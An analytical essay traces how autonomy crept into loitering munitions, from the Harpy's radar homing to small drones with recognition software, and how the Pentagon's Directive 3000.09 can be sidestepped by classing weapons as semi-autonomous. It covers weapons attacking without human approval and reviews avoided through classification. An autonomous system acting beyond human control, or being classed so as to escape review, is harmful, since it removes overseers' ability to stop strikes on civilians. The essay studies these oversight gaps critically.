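# The gradual growth of autonomy in loitering munitions and its lessons for governing AI agents

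## What a loitering munition does and which steps a machine can take over

A loitering munition is an armed drone that can wait over an area before diving into a target. Its warhead is built in, so an attack destroys the drone too. Israeli companies began developing these weapons in the 1980s for use against air-defence radars. Attackers often knew roughly where a radar was, but not its exact position. The early models were large, such as the Israeli Harpy, which weighs about 130 kg. Since the early 2010s, manufacturers have concentrated on models that a soldier can carry, many weighing around 10 kg, for use against vehicles and people. *Loitering Munitions and Unpredictability* (Bode and Watts, 2023), a study of 24 models, cites an estimate that ten countries made these weapons in 2017 and almost 24 by mid-2022.

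A crew usually fires a guided missile at a known target, and the missile has little time or space to search for another. The crew of a loitering munition may launch it knowing only the kind of target and the rough area, and on many models they can call off the dive at a late stage. The FPV ("first-person view") drone is a related but cheaper small aircraft that a pilot flies using the view from its camera, and it often carries an explosive charge. It may not loiter, but engineers have fitted it with the same tracking and recognition software, so the histories of the two overlap.

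### One attack from launch to impact

The Harop is a convenient example of a loitering munition because its maker, Israel Aerospace Industries, describes the operator's part in some detail. Before launch the crew programs a holding area, and the aircraft flies there by itself and circles. The operator then directs it to the target area, picks a target on the video and orders the attack. The Harop tracks the target and dives. If something changes on the ground, the operator can abort and attack again with the same aircraft.

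"Operator" is shorthand. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, a 2026 paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, counts three to six people behind a single FPV strike in Ukraine, among them the pilot, an engineer who prepares the payload and a commander who makes the decision to engage. Software can take over some part of what these people do at every step:

| Step | What the operator does | What software can do | If the radio link to the operator fails |
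|---|---|---|---|
| Fly to the area | Enters a route or a loitering area | Follows the route | The flight can continue, but nobody can redirect it |
| Search | Points the camera and watches the video | Flies the search pattern and steadies the camera | The operator loses the video |
| Detect | Notices an object | Flags objects or signals that match stored criteria | Only onboard detection remains |
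| Identify | Judges what the object is and whether an attack on it is lawful | Assigns the object to a stored class | The human judgement is gone |
| Select | Chooses one object to attack | Ranks or picks objects by preset criteria | No attack follows, unless software may select |
| Track | Keeps the object in view by hand, or marks it once | Follows the object from frame to frame | Only onboard tracking continues |
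| Strike | Steers the dive, or authorises it | Steers into the target | A dive under manual control fails; an automatic one can continue |
| Abort | Calls off the dive | Breaks off if the target signal disappears | Nobody can call off the dive |

Radio jamming can cut this control link and drown out the satellite signals a drone uses to work out its position. An operator who loses only satellite navigation can still fly by camera, but most unmanned systems that lose the control link become, in CSIS's words, "scrap that falls out of the sky or drifts off course". Some are programmed to return to base or make an emergency landing, according to *Mapping the Development of Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2017), a survey of 381 military systems by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI).

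If the link drops before anyone has chosen a target, a drone without recognition software has nothing to attack. If it drops after the operator has marked a target, onboard software can finish the dive, but the operator can no longer see a civilian who walks into the camera's view in the last seconds, or abort the attack.

*Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two uses of what the industry calls "last mile" autonomy. In the first, the weapon makes the final choice of target within limits that people set beforehand. In the second, autonomy is a fallback for when the weapon loses its communication link. "Fallback" may allow more autonomy than it suggests, because it could cover both a drone that completes its dive on the object its pilot marked and one that starts searching for a new object.

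### Mobility functions and targeting functions

Most automation in military machines concerns movement. SIPRI found self-directed movement in 277 of the 336 mobile systems in its data, and some automation of targeting in at least 154 systems. Among those 154 systems, 50 left the decision to attack to a human operator, while 49, mostly defences against incoming projectiles, could engage without an operator's direct involvement. Another 24 only gathered target information, and SIPRI could not tell from public sources whether the remaining 31 could fire by themselves. The figures exclude guided munitions such as cruise missiles.

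The Warmate, a small loitering munition from the Polish firm WB Group, illustrates mobility functions. Bode and Watts list its advertised flight modes: following a preset route, circling an area, flying straight in the direction of the camera, and holding a slow dive while the operator selects a target. None of these modes selects the target, but they still affect targeting because they change the operator's job from flying the aircraft to telling it where to look. WB Group claims that one person can control up to ten Warmates at once, which would leave that person less time for each target than someone flying a single aircraft.

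Homing is hard to classify because it involves both mobility and targeting. SIPRI classes it as mobility, since the system directs its own motion. *The Russia-Ukraine Drone War*, a CSIS event transcript, takes a similar approach to FPV drones. It describes an add-on module with a camera and chip that provides navigation, including the "last-mile" function, and treats target recognition as a separate function of the module. But a drone can home on a moving object only if software tracks that object, and tracking is a targeting function. A workshop trying to restore navigation under jamming may therefore also install a targeting function without anyone thinking of it as one.

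### Target lock, terminal guidance and target recognition

Suppose the drone's camera shows a tank, and the operator puts a marker on it. This step is called target lock. In a simple tracker, software stores the patch of pixels inside the marker and searches each new frame for the closest match. If the match is left of centre, the autopilot turns left. The autopilot makes many such corrections a second, which bring the drone down on the tank even if the tank is moving. This last, automatic stretch of the flight is called terminal guidance. The tracker doesn't check what the object is, so the drone would dive at a bus or a barn in the same way if the operator had marked one.

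The Institute for the Study of War (2025), a US research group, said that Russian and Ukrainian drones with machine vision store an image of a target and lock onto it, but cannot tell targets apart by themselves.

Automatic target recognition software compares sensor data with descriptions of target types and outputs a label such as "tank", which the tracker cannot do. Engineers invented it in the 1970s, and for decades it worked by matching a target's signature against a stored library of templates. According to SIPRI, such systems recognised tanks largely by shape and height and submarines by sound. They worked well in good weather against a plain background, but false detections rose sharply in bad weather or cluttered scenes. The few that detected people could tell that a target was human but not whether it was a soldier or a civilian.

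Recognition software based on machine learning, which derives its own criteria from example images, is now used in combat, though SIPRI wrote in 2017 that it had not left the laboratory. CSIS's *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, from March 2025, reports that recognition range in combat had grown from 300 metres to about a kilometre on average, and by 2026 CSIS described target recognition as routine in Ukraine. This seems to conflict with the Institute for the Study of War's account from June 2025, probably because the two describe different equipment, since many drones can track a target but not recognise one.

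The maker of the Cheongeom, a South Korean anti-tank missile, advertises that its learned recogniser was trained on more than 800,000 image frames. Wood and colleagues calculate that this is between 3.7 and 9.25 hours of footage at film or computer frame rates, and doubt that it is enough. The comparison is a little unfair, since well-chosen stills vary far more than neighbouring frames of a film. Still, the number of frames is little help in judging how far to trust the recogniser unless we also know which vehicles they show, in what weather and under what camouflage.

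The two kinds of software also work together. A recogniser can draw a box around a possible tank, the operator can confirm it with a click, and a tracker can take over for the dive. Without the click, the same two programs make a weapon that selects its own target. The engineering change may be small, which is one reason why it is so hard to judge human control from a list of parts.

### Why "autonomous" is not a yes-or-no property

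US policy calls a weapon autonomous if, once activated, it can select and engage targets without further operator intervention. Lundgren and Wood (2026), in *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems*, consider this kind of test a reasonable start but far too broad for most purposes, because it covers decades-old anti-radar missiles and even landmines. They treat autonomy as a sliding scale and want any description of a weapon to name its autonomous functions and its class of target. They are much less troubled by software that tracks a target a person has already identified than by software that finds the target and leaves a person to track it.

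A single scale can't describe a weapon's autonomy, because how many steps it automates and what it can attack vary separately. An anti-radar munition may carry out every step from search to impact without anyone's approval, but it can attack only objects that emit the right radar signal. An FPV drone with a simple tracker automates only the last seconds of flight. Its pilot looks at each target before marking it, but can mark almost anything, including a person.

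Area and duration complicate the comparison further. *Increasing Autonomy in Weapons Systems*, from the Stop Killer Robots campaign, singles out larger areas, longer operation and more changeable target descriptions as the developments that put human control in doubt. Whoever launches a weapon relies on what they know about the area at that moment, and that knowledge becomes outdated. Bode and Watts list an advertised endurance of nine hours for the Harpy and fifteen minutes for the Spike Firefly, a small Israeli model for urban fighting. A check for civilians before launch is therefore much more useful for the Firefly than for the Harpy.

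Large military objects are easier to identify than people because they have distinctive signatures and few civilian look-alikes. A gesture of surrender can also change a person's legal status. Loitering munitions in the 1980s targeted radars, but Bode and Watts found that 14 of the 24 weapons they studied can carry a fragmentation warhead for use against people.

"Human in the loop" ordinarily means that a person must approve each strike before it happens, while "on the loop" usually describes a supervisor who can only intervene. But one table in Bode and Watts puts human approval of targets that the system has identified "on the loop", while their summary describes operators who authorise such strikes as "in the loop". Since even careful specialists can apply both labels to the same arrangement, a manufacturer's use of either is weak evidence of what the person actually does. It is safer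 to ask what the person sees, how long they have, and what happens if they do nothing.

### The claim and five questions to test it

One account of this history holds that autonomy in loitering munitions grew through purchases and wartime repairs, without any government ever deciding how much human control to give up. "Autonomy creep" is a convenient name for this growth by small steps, none of which anyone treats as a question of human control. Bode and Watts come close to this view when they argue that these weapons have set precedents for acceptable control that nobody has openly acknowledged or scrutinised. Their evidence is strong on what the weapons can do but much weaker on what officials discussed, because ministries may have debated the matter in private.

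Testing the claim means putting the same questions to each weapon:

1. Which function did the weapon gain, and at which step of the attack?
2. Who added it: a manufacturer, a ministry, or soldiers and volunteers near the front?
3. What reason did they give?
4. Which rule applied, whether a national policy or the legal review of new weapons that Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires?
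5. Did anyone ask a person with authority to decide about human control, as distinct from price, range or hit rate?

The last question matters most. A minister's recorded decision to permit or forbid strikes without human approval would count against the claim for that weapon, but an order for several hundred drones that meet a range requirement would not. Some cases will fall in between. A ministry that writes "must hit the target after loss of link" into a tender has made a decision about human control, whether or not the officials saw it that way. An answer of "no" would not show that the function was a bad idea, since the person with authority might well have agreed to it if asked.

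### What open sources can and cannot show

Most public information about these weapons originates with their manufacturers, who have reason to exaggerate autonomy in brochures and play it down at the United Nations. The political scientist Michael Horowitz, whom Bode and Watts quote, observes that what they sell as "autonomy" is often just flight correction toward a target that a person has identified. Some manufacturers publish almost nothing, so Wood and colleagues acknowledge making educated guesses about the more secret systems.

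Rules of engagement, the orders on when a crew may attack and whose approval it needs, are usually secret too. Two armies can buy the same munition and use it under different orders. A function may also be latent, meaning that it is in the software but is switched off, undeclared or not known to have been used in combat. Video of a strike seldom shows whether a pilot controlled the dive, because piloted and automatic dives can look identical from outside.

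Independent analysts also use loose wording. A CSIS paper states that "no one has fielded true end-to-end edge autonomy", meaning a drone that does everything from planning its route to choosing how to strike, but later says that Russia is already fielding "fully autonomous systems" in Ukraine. Both statements can be true only if "fully autonomous" means something less than end-to-end autonomy. Accounts from people who build the software tend to be more useful when they name functions. In Euromaidan Press' *Killer robots don't exist yet but Ukraine and Russia are getting closer*, a drone programmer in Ukraine's National Guard speaks of "task-level autonomy" and lists automatic tracking, assisted navigation, terminal guidance and visual locking. Each corresponds to a step in an attack, but the list does not include finding or choosing the target.

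## Harpy and Harop: from radar hunting to targets chosen by an operator

An air-defence radar has to transmit to detect aircraft, and anyone with a suitable receiver can trace the transmission back to the antenna. Israel Aerospace Industries (IAI) built the Harpy, which it first tested in 1989, to exploit this weakness. It carries a radio receiver and a high-explosive warhead but no camera, so nobody can look at the target before the Harpy dives.

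### How the Harpy finds a radar

Before launch, the crew program the Harpy with a loitering area and the radio frequencies of the radars they want to destroy. The Harpy flies to the area and circles while its receiver scans for a match. When it finds one, it homes in on the signal and dives, without further human approval. The crew have decided to destroy whatever enemy radars are transmitting in that area while the Harpy is circling, but "the Harpy itself chooses the specific radar it targets", as the defence analyst Paul Scharre writes in a passage that Bode and Watts quote.

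If the radar crew switch off their transmitter, the Harpy has no signal to follow. *Automation and Autonomy in Loitering Munitions Catalogue (v.1)* (Watts and Bode, 2023), the data volume behind the same two researchers' report, lists an automatic abort for this case, in which the aircraft breaks off its dive and goes back to circling. It can stay in the air for hours and attack again as soon as the crew transmit. While the radar is off, it detects nothing, so a Harpy can suppress an air defence without hitting it.

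The abort depends only on the radar's signal. If a civilian car stops beside a radar that is still transmitting, the receiver picks up the same signal and the dive continues.

Around 2000 IAI developed a data link that let people assign targets to the Harpy remotely. In 2016 it showed the Harpy NG, whose receiver covers 0.8 to 18 GHz instead of 2 to 18. The wider band lets it attack more kinds of radar, still without a person approving the attack. If the NG can't find its assigned target, it can attack a secondary one or ditch in an area that the crew set beforehand. Bode and Watts caution that it is unclear whether any army has fielded the Harpy in its autonomous mode.

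### Why the Harpy drew little objection

The Harpy fits the US definition of an autonomous weapon, yet China, India, South Korea and Turkey all bought it with little public argument about human control. The best-known dispute over the weapon was about who owned it. In 2004, after China had sent its Harpies back to Israel for an upgrade, the United States demanded that Israel keep them because it feared they would be used in a war over Taiwan. Israel returned them in 2005 without the upgrade.

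The type of target is part of the explanation. The law of war treats some objects as military "by nature", including air-defence radars, which remain military whatever their crews are doing. A bridge becomes a lawful target only through its location, purpose or use, and a soldier who surrenders is no longer a lawful target. Bode and Watts argue that a target description stored in a machine may be reasonable for objects that are military by nature, because civilians are unlikely to be using them, but not for bridges or people.

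The argument has limits even for radars. Airports and ships use radar too, so much depends on how well the crew's list of frequencies separates military radars from civilian ones. A match also gives no information about what stands next to the antenna. Bode and Watts want states to confine autonomous weapons to objects that are military by nature and to limit the area and duration of their use. The Harpy, which IAI advertises as having a range of 200 km, would meet the first condition much better than the second.

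### What the Harop changed

IAI began work on the Harop in the late 1990s and unveiled it in 2009. It added daylight and infrared cameras and a two-way data link to the Harpy design, so that an operator could choose the target on video and call off the dive. With the original Harpy, people made decisions only before launch. The Harop had less autonomy in selecting targets than the Harpy, although tracking and the dive stayed automatic.

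The camera also widened the range of targets. The Harpy can hit only something that transmits, but a Harop operator can attack anything they can recognise on a screen, moving or stationary, including a radar that has gone silent.

These two changes are probably connected. No list could describe a command post or a truck full of soldiers the way a list of frequencies describes a radar, and recognition software of the 1990s was poor at anything beyond a few distinctive shapes, so a person had to look. If this inference from the design is right, the operator was there because software couldn't identify these targets, and better software would remove that reason for having one.

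IAI's Mini Harpy, announced in 2019, also selects its own targets only when a radio signal identifies them. It carries both a radio receiver and cameras. According to the trade reports that Watts and Bode collected, it can attack a transmitting target fully autonomously, but an operator has to guide it by camera against a silent one. The receiver can also point the camera at the source of a signal so that the operator can inspect the target and approve the attack.

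It is less clear whether the Harop can still hunt radars alone. Defence Blog's *Azerbaijan’s loitering munition spotted during military exercises* describes two guidance modes. In one, the Harop homes on radio emissions by itself, and in the other, the operator selects a target by camera. Watts and Bode quote analysts who agree, but list only cameras under "sensors". A Harop without a radio receiver could not home on a radar, so either their entry is incomplete or some of the analysts have confused the Harop with the Harpy.

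### Azerbaijan's strikes in 2016 and 2020

The Harop was probably first used in combat in April 2016, during fighting between Azerbaijan and Armenia over the region of Nagorno-Karabakh. A spokesman for Armenia's defence ministry said that an Azerbaijani Harop had hit a bus carrying military volunteers and killed seven of them. One journalist later asked whether these were the first people killed by a "killer robot". Bode and Watts reply that nobody can judge this without knowing the details of the strike.

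A bus gives off no radar signal, so radar homing can't explain the attack. It is far more likely that an operator picked the bus out on video. A bus full of volunteers on their way to the front is a military target only because of how its passengers are using it, and on a screen it looks like any other bus. Whether the operator had good grounds for the attack therefore depends on what they knew about the people on board, which the public accounts don't cover.

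Azerbaijan used loitering munitions on a much larger scale in the war of 27 September to 10 November 2020. Using SIPRI arms-transfer data, Bode and Watts estimate that it had about 50 Harops, 80 Orbiter 1Ks (13 kg) and 100 SkyStrikers (35 kg). The last two are smaller Israeli weapons. An Azerbaijani presidential adviser called the Harop "very effective".

Early in the war the main targets were radars and missile launchers. Azerbaijan reportedly converted old Antonov An-2 biplanes to remote control and flew them towards Armenian air defences as bait. Radars that tracked the biplanes revealed their own positions, and Harops then attacked the radars. If the Harop does have a radar-homing mode, this is the episode in which it is most likely to have selected the target itself. But an operator could also have chosen the target, using a camera to find a transmitter that other equipment had located.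 Video of a Harop apparently destroying a radar from an S-300 air-defence system is consistent with either possibility.

As the war went on, Azerbaijan used the weapons against artillery, armour, supply lines and soldiers in assembly areas. The manufacturers say a person approves such strikes. Elbit Systems calls its SkyStriker "fully autonomous", but in the same sentence limits it to "operator-designated targets". It also says the operator can abort until two seconds before impact. Press coverage in 2015 said the Orbiter 1K scanned an area, detected a target and destroyed it independently, but a 2018 account described an operator who flies the aircraft or watches its video throughout.

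None of this shows what Azerbaijani crews actually did. Analysts who counted Armenia's wrecked vehicles from photographs and video could rarely tell which munition had hit them. About 4,000 Armenian soldiers died in the war, but it is not known how many were killed by loitering munitions, or how many died in strikes without human approval. Judging by the manufacturers' descriptions, operators probably controlled the strikes, but there may have been exceptions.

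### India in 2025 and the spread of the design

Harops appeared again in the fighting between India and Pakistan in May 2025. Pakistan's military said that India was using them, according to Globes' *Pakistan claims success intercepting India's IAI suicide drones*, and the Israeli business site CTech also listed Kashmir among the places where armies had used Israeli loitering munitions. The Kashmir Monitor's *Netanyahu hails Israeli weapons used in India's Op Sindoor* describes the Harpy as a weapon that detects and strikes radars autonomously, but this is a general description of the product, not a report of how India selected any target. The difference between the two weapons matters here because a Harop strike, unlike a Harpy strike, suggests an operator with a camera.

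In February 2026 Armenia, which had been attacked with the Harop in 2016 and 2020, unveiled a drone that looks much like it. An Israeli defence executive said in Globes' *Armenia unveils suicide drone resembling IAI’s Harop* (2026) that the know-how had probably come from India, but IAI did not accept this assessment. By June IAI had teamed up with the US company Palladyne AI to sell the Harpy and the Harop to the US Department of War, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Israel Aerospace Industries, Palladyne AI to team up to sell Harpy*. The Harpy, designed in the 1980s, may therefore have to go through an American approval process written long after it.

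### Where things stood in 2023

By 2023 most loitering munitions looked quite unlike the Harpy. Watts and Bode's catalogue covers 24 of them, made in ten countries and acquired by at least 16 states. The two researchers wanted to include the established producers (Israel and the United States), countries that had entered the market since the early 2010s, and weapons that had seen combat. They also included some projects that never reached service, such as the British Fire Shadow. They left out drones used by armed groups, and also Iran's Shahed-136, partly because data were scarce and partly because it may not count as a loitering munition.

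Watts and Bode relied first on manufacturers and defence ministries, then on the defence press, other catalogues and social media. Native speakers helped with the Chinese and Russian material. Watts and Bode had not watched any of the weapons in tests, and they call their entries indicative rather than definite. The sample is not random, so a figure such as "14 of 24" does not mean that 58% of all loitering munitions have a given feature.

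Sorting the weapons they name by main target gives the following picture:

| Main target | Weapons | Can carry a fragmentation warhead for use against people | Described as having target recognition software |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radars (3) | Harpy, Harop (Israel); Chien Hsiang (Taiwan) | 0 | 0 |
| Tanks and other armour (8) | Hero-120, SkyStriker (Israel); Phoenix Ghost, Switchblade 600 (US); Devil Killer (South Korea); Fire Shadow (UK); Lancet-3 (Russia); WS-43 (China) | 2 | 2 |
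| People and unarmoured vehicles (13) | Hero-30, Orbiter 1K, Rotem L, Spike Firefly (Israel); Battlehawk, Switchblade 300 (US); Alpagu, Kargu-2 (Turkey); CH-901 (China); Drone 40 (Australia); Fire Cardinal (Taiwan); KUB-BLA (Russia); Warmate (Poland) | 12 | 6 |
| All 24 | | 14 | At least 8 |

All 24 munitions appear to have some automatic navigation. Manufacturers advertise 18 of them for use in towns and cities, and most have a function for calling off the strike.

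The eight weapons do not include the Harpy, although it selects its own targets, apparently because Watts and Bode reserve the category for software that classifies objects and exclude receivers that match frequencies. They do include the Devil Killer, whose maker never found a customer. The eight are therefore not a full list of weapons that could attack without approval, and not all of them are in service. The report also contains small errors. For example, it gives a range of 5 to 50 km for the weapons aimed at armour and people, but lists the Orbiter 1K and the SkyStriker at 100 km. These errors don't change the main pattern, which is that recognition software appears mostly in weapons meant for use against people and light vehicles.

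The shift in targets came partly from the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan, which created demand for small weapons that infantry and special forces could use against fighters without tanks or radars, and partly from smaller components, which made such weapons possible. Interchangeable warheads then blurred the line between anti-personnel and anti-tank weapons. A Warmate crew can fit either type of charge, so the crew partly determines the weapon's purpose shortly before launch.

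### Human approval and latent capability

Most of the manufacturers in the catalogue say that a person must approve each strike. Bode and Watts accept that this is how the companies sell the weapons, but conclude that the weapons apparently also have a latent capability to carry an attack from identification to impact without anyone's approval. A munition that already navigates, recognises objects and tracks them has most of what a complete attack needs. The Australian company DefendTex, for example, has promised that its systems will never acquire and attack a target without a person's authorisation, yet its Drone 40 is one of the eight with recognition software. The promise is consistent with the software because it concerns how the weapon will be used, which a later software version or a different owner could change.

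It is less certain how far the finding extends. Bode and Watts attribute latent capability to "some" weapons in one passage, to "many" in another, and seemingly to all the weapons they examined in their summary of results. The inference is reasonable for the eight with recognition software, but the brochures provide weaker support for several others. For example, WB Group advertises a "fully autonomous attack mode" for the Warmate, but this mode works on selected targets through video tracking, which sounds like terminal guidance after a target lock.

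Bode and Watts say they don't know whether any army uses these functions. They worry partly that an operator who remains in charge may accept whatever the software suggests when under fire, with little time and a poor view. Psychologists call this tendency automation bias. Bode and Watts also think an army that has the capability may eventually use it.

Supporters of loitering munitions argue that a weapon that can wait and watch gives its crew a better chance of telling soldiers from civilians than a mortar or a rocket does. This is a good argument for the camera, the data link and the abort button, but it doesn't apply when the software selects the target and nobody is watching.

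### The five questions, from the Harpy to infantry weapons

As loitering munitions shrank, some functions became more autonomous and others less. A person again selected the target, navigation stayed automatic, and manufacturers commonly advertised automatic tracking after a target lock. Some of the small weapons then gained recognition software that can do part of the operator's work of finding and identifying targets.

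Manufacturers added these functions, often to win an army contract. A US Army programme that began in 2008 attracted both the Battlehawk and the Switchblade 300, and the Switchblade won most of the orders. The published reasons are about military usefulness. IAI's Boaz Levi said the Green Dragon, a smaller Harop from 2016, would strengthen infantry and special operations units, especially in urban areas. General David Berger, then head of the US Marine Corps, valued precise strikes beyond the reach of a unit's own mortars and artillery. Neither man's reasons addressed how much of the decision to attack should belong to a person.

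Australia, Poland and the United Kingdom are parties to Additional Protocol I, so Article 36 requires them to review new weapons. Israel, Turkey and the United States are not parties. Even where the duty exists, reviewers assess whether the state can use the weapon lawfully. They could pass a munition with dormant recognition software on the understanding that an operator approves every strike, without specifying who may later change that arrangement.

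The public record contains little on the fifth question, whether anyone with authority made a decision about human control. Watts and Bode's entries for the Harpy and the Harop cover tests, sales and upgrades, but include no ruling by a minister or commander on whether software may select a target. The closest thing to a refusal came from Germany, which signed a contract for Harops in 2009 and tested them together with a surveillance drone, but did not buy the combined system. Watts and Bode give no reason, and cost or performance could explain the decision as well as an objection of principle could.

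The idea of autonomy creep therefore only partly fits this period. The change from the Harpy to the Harop let people choose each target, which they had not done before. The range of targets grew step by step, from radars to vehicles to individual soldiers, and for most of that time manufacturers could say that an operator chose each one. If recognition software now takes over that choice, it will do so in weapons that can attack almost anything, whereas the Harpy was easy to accept because it attacked only radars.

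## Switchblade and the Pentagon's rule on autonomous weapons

In November 2012 the US Department of Defense issued Directive 3000.09, a rule for weapons whose software can choose the target. Most such weapons need approval from senior officials before the armed forces develop them and again before anyone uses them in operations. The Army was already buying the Switchblade when the directive came out. This small loitering munition follows a target that a soldier has picked, so it doesn't need senior approval. A software update that let it choose targets itself could change that, but it is far from certain that the right officials would hear about the update.

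### How the Army came to buy the Switchblade

The Army began its Lethal Miniature Aerial Missile System programme in 2008. It wanted a weapon that a soldier could carry in a rucksack and use against someone behind a wall or a ridge, without waiting for aircraft. The American drone maker AeroVironment offered the Switchblade 300, which weighs about 2.5 kg and unfolds its wings after leaving a launch tube. The Army placed its first orders in 2011, and soldiers had it in Afghanistan the following year.

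The operator marks a target on a hand-held controller, and the Switchblade tracks it and steers its own dive. AeroVironment advertises a "wave-off", which lets the operator call off the dive and look for another target. The Harop divides tasks between operator and weapon in much the same way, but it is far too big for one soldier to carry.

The larger Switchblade 600 carries an anti-armour warhead. According to Just Security's mid-2026 analysis *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, earlier versions could keep pursuing a selected target after the data link failed. Operators still flew them until the final dive, when they gave up control.

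These are practical improvements for a soldier with a moving target and an unreliable radio. When the programme began, the Pentagon had no directive requiring anyone to treat them as an issue of human control.

### What counts as autonomous

The latest public version of the Pentagon's rule is the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), which replaced the 2012 version. A weapon that can select and engage targets by itself counts as autonomous even if a supervisor can override it. A semi-autonomous weapon is "intended to only engage individual targets or specific target groups" that an operator has selected. A particular formation of enemy tanks is a specific target group, but the set of all tanks of one model is not.

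The Pentagon's definitions of autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons overlap, because the first depends on what a weapon can do and the second on what people intend it to do. A munition that could choose its own targets, but whose crews always choose for it, fits both. In practice, intention decides whether such a weapon needs senior review, because a semi-autonomous weapon is exempt as long as nobody intends any of its modes to work autonomously. A declared autonomous mode would trigger the review even if crews rarely used it, but the capabilities that Bode and Watts inferred from manufacturers' brochures would not trigger it as long as they stayed latent.

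Just Security describes the Altius, a drone from the US company Anduril, as able to carry out a whole mission by itself, with an operator who can intervene. Yet in a 2023 interview, Anduril's chief executive said that the operator makes the final decision to attack or abort. The company's procedures may therefore keep the Altius in the semi-autonomous category, although its software could let it operate as an autonomous weapon.

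A semi-autonomous weapon's software may find, track and identify potential targets, point them out to the operator, rank the ones the operator has selected, time the firing and steer the final approach. The operator must keep control over selecting targets.

The directive also treats homing missiles as semi-autonomous, including "fire and forget" missiles and those that lock on to a target only after launch. A missile that locks on after launch flies towards an area, switches on its seeker and homes in on what the seeker finds. Software picks the object, but the crew time and aim the launch so that the only target in the seeker's view is probably the one they chose. Relying on tactics for human control is reasonable for a missile that arrives within a minute or two. It is less so for a munition that circles for half an hour, because other vehicles have time to drive into view.

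Applied to some familiar weapons, the definitions give these results:

| Weapon | Category | Senior review? |
|---|---|---|
| FPV drone that a pilot steers by hand until impact | Probably outside the directive, which leaves out manually guided munitions | No |
| Switchblade following a target that the operator marked | Semi-autonomous | No |
| Missile that locks on after launch | Semi-autonomous, if the crew's tactics make it likely that only the chosen target is in view | No |
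| Supervised gun that shoots down missiles attacking a crewed ship | Autonomous, but exempt | No |
| Harpy circling until it detects a radar on its list | Autonomous | Yes |

The Pentagon publishes no such list, so these classifications are based on the definitions and on public descriptions of the weapons. The Harpy is the clearest case because its crew chooses a class of radar rather than an individual radar. If the Pentagon buys the Harpy from IAI and Palladyne AI, the weapon should need the full review unless someone waives that requirement.

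### The senior review and the ways around it

An autonomous weapon goes through the review twice. Before formal development, it needs the approval of the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. Before fielding, it needs approval again, with the under secretary for acquisition replacing the under secretary for research and engineering. Fielding means any operational use, including of prototypes, so buying a weapon through a fast-track programme doesn't avoid the second review.

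At the development stage, the officials check that the design allows "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". They also check that the weapon can keep its attacks within the time and area the commander intended, and that its way of choosing targets accounts for risks to people and objects other than the targets. Before the weapon is fielded, they look for trained operators, evidence from realistic tests, a completed legal review and a plan for monitoring the weapon in use.

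"Appropriate" is a flexible term, according to a 2018 government paper quoted in the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026). The primer adds that the directive requires human judgement about how, when, where and why to use a weapon, but not manual control of it. A commander's decision to send a munition into a defined area could therefore satisfy the standard even if no one sees the target.

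Three groups of weapons besides semi-autonomous ones are exempt from the review. The first is supervised systems that defend bases and crewed vehicles or ships against sudden or massed attacks, as long as they target equipment. A similar exemption, added in 2023, covers supervised systems that defend unmanned vehicles. The third group is non-lethal weapons that act on equipment without physical impact, such as those used in some kinds of electronic attack. Zachary Kallenborn, a policy fellow at George Mason University, told Breaking Defense that under the 2023 exemption, almost any weapon on a drone in enemy territory could count as defending the drone.

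The deputy secretary of defence can waive both reviews in cases of urgent military need, and the directive sets no limit on how long a waiver lasts. Congress has since required the Pentagon to report every waiver to the defence committees within 30 days, with the reason, a description of the weapon and the expected duration. The statute, reproduced in AGORA's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061*, also covers any directive that replaces 3000.09. According to the Congressional Research Service, the Pentagon must also notify the committees within 30 days of any change to the directive and report annually through 2029 on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons.

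These rules help little if someone misclassifies a weapon. A semi-autonomous weapon needs no waiver, so there is no waiver to report to Congress. The military service that wants the weapon makes the initial decision on whether to submit it for review, and is supposed to document any exemption under Pentagon acquisition rules. A working group of officials can advise on whether a weapon needs the review, but only if the service asks.

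### Whether anyone has used the review

In March 2019, more than six years after the directive took effect, a spokesperson said that the Pentagon had not yet had to put any weapon through the senior review. Breaking Defense, which received the statement, suggested that either no proposed weapon had met the conditions for review or the Pentagon had waived the review for those that did. Research and field experiments are also outside the process, so a project could go on for years without reaching the first review. The statement does establish that the Switchblade, in soldiers' hands since 2012, had not needed a senior review by 2019.

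Later statements are much less clear. In January 2023 the Pentagon told campaigners that it could not comment on particular weapons. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) reported that a senior official said in August, "We have started that process," but would not give details because they were classified. The remark could mean that officials were reviewing an actual weapon, or only that they had begun to apply the new procedure. A spokesperson declined to clarify in September.

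No clearer public statement seems to have followed the 2019 answer, which is too old to describe the present. DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy*, from June 2026, still found the department "largely unforthcoming" about how it applies the directive. Just Security argues that, on a natural reading, the US military does not currently authorise fully autonomous offensive weapons, and it knows of no report to the contrary. But the Congressional Research Service states that US policy does not prohibit them. The directive's text supports this, because it allows three officials to approve such a weapon, and the public might not find out if they did.

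### One munition and three updates

Suppose a US Army operator marks a truck on the video from a small munition like the Switchblade, and the munition follows it. Suppose also that the manufacturer delivers three software updates over several years.

The first lets the munition keep its lock and finish the dive when the link drops. It remains semi-autonomous, since a person selected the truck and the directive explicitly allows terminal guidance towards a selected target. However, the operator can no longer abort the attack. The directive also requires even a semi-autonomous weapon to complete its attack within the time and area that the commander and operator intended, or else break off or obtain more input from the operator. Without a link, it can't obtain more input. If the truck drives into a crowded market outside the intended area, the munition should break off, but because its tracker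 can't recognise a market, it can do so only if someone has programmed a boundary.

The next step is recognition software, which draws boxes around possible targets so that the operator can confirm one. A weapon with this software is also semi-autonomous, because a person still selects the target. The directive requires an interface that trained operators readily understand, but it sets no minimum time for looking at a target and no limit on how many targets one person may confirm. The weapon is classed as semi-autonomous whether its operator studies one vehicle for a minute or clicks through twenty boxes in that time.

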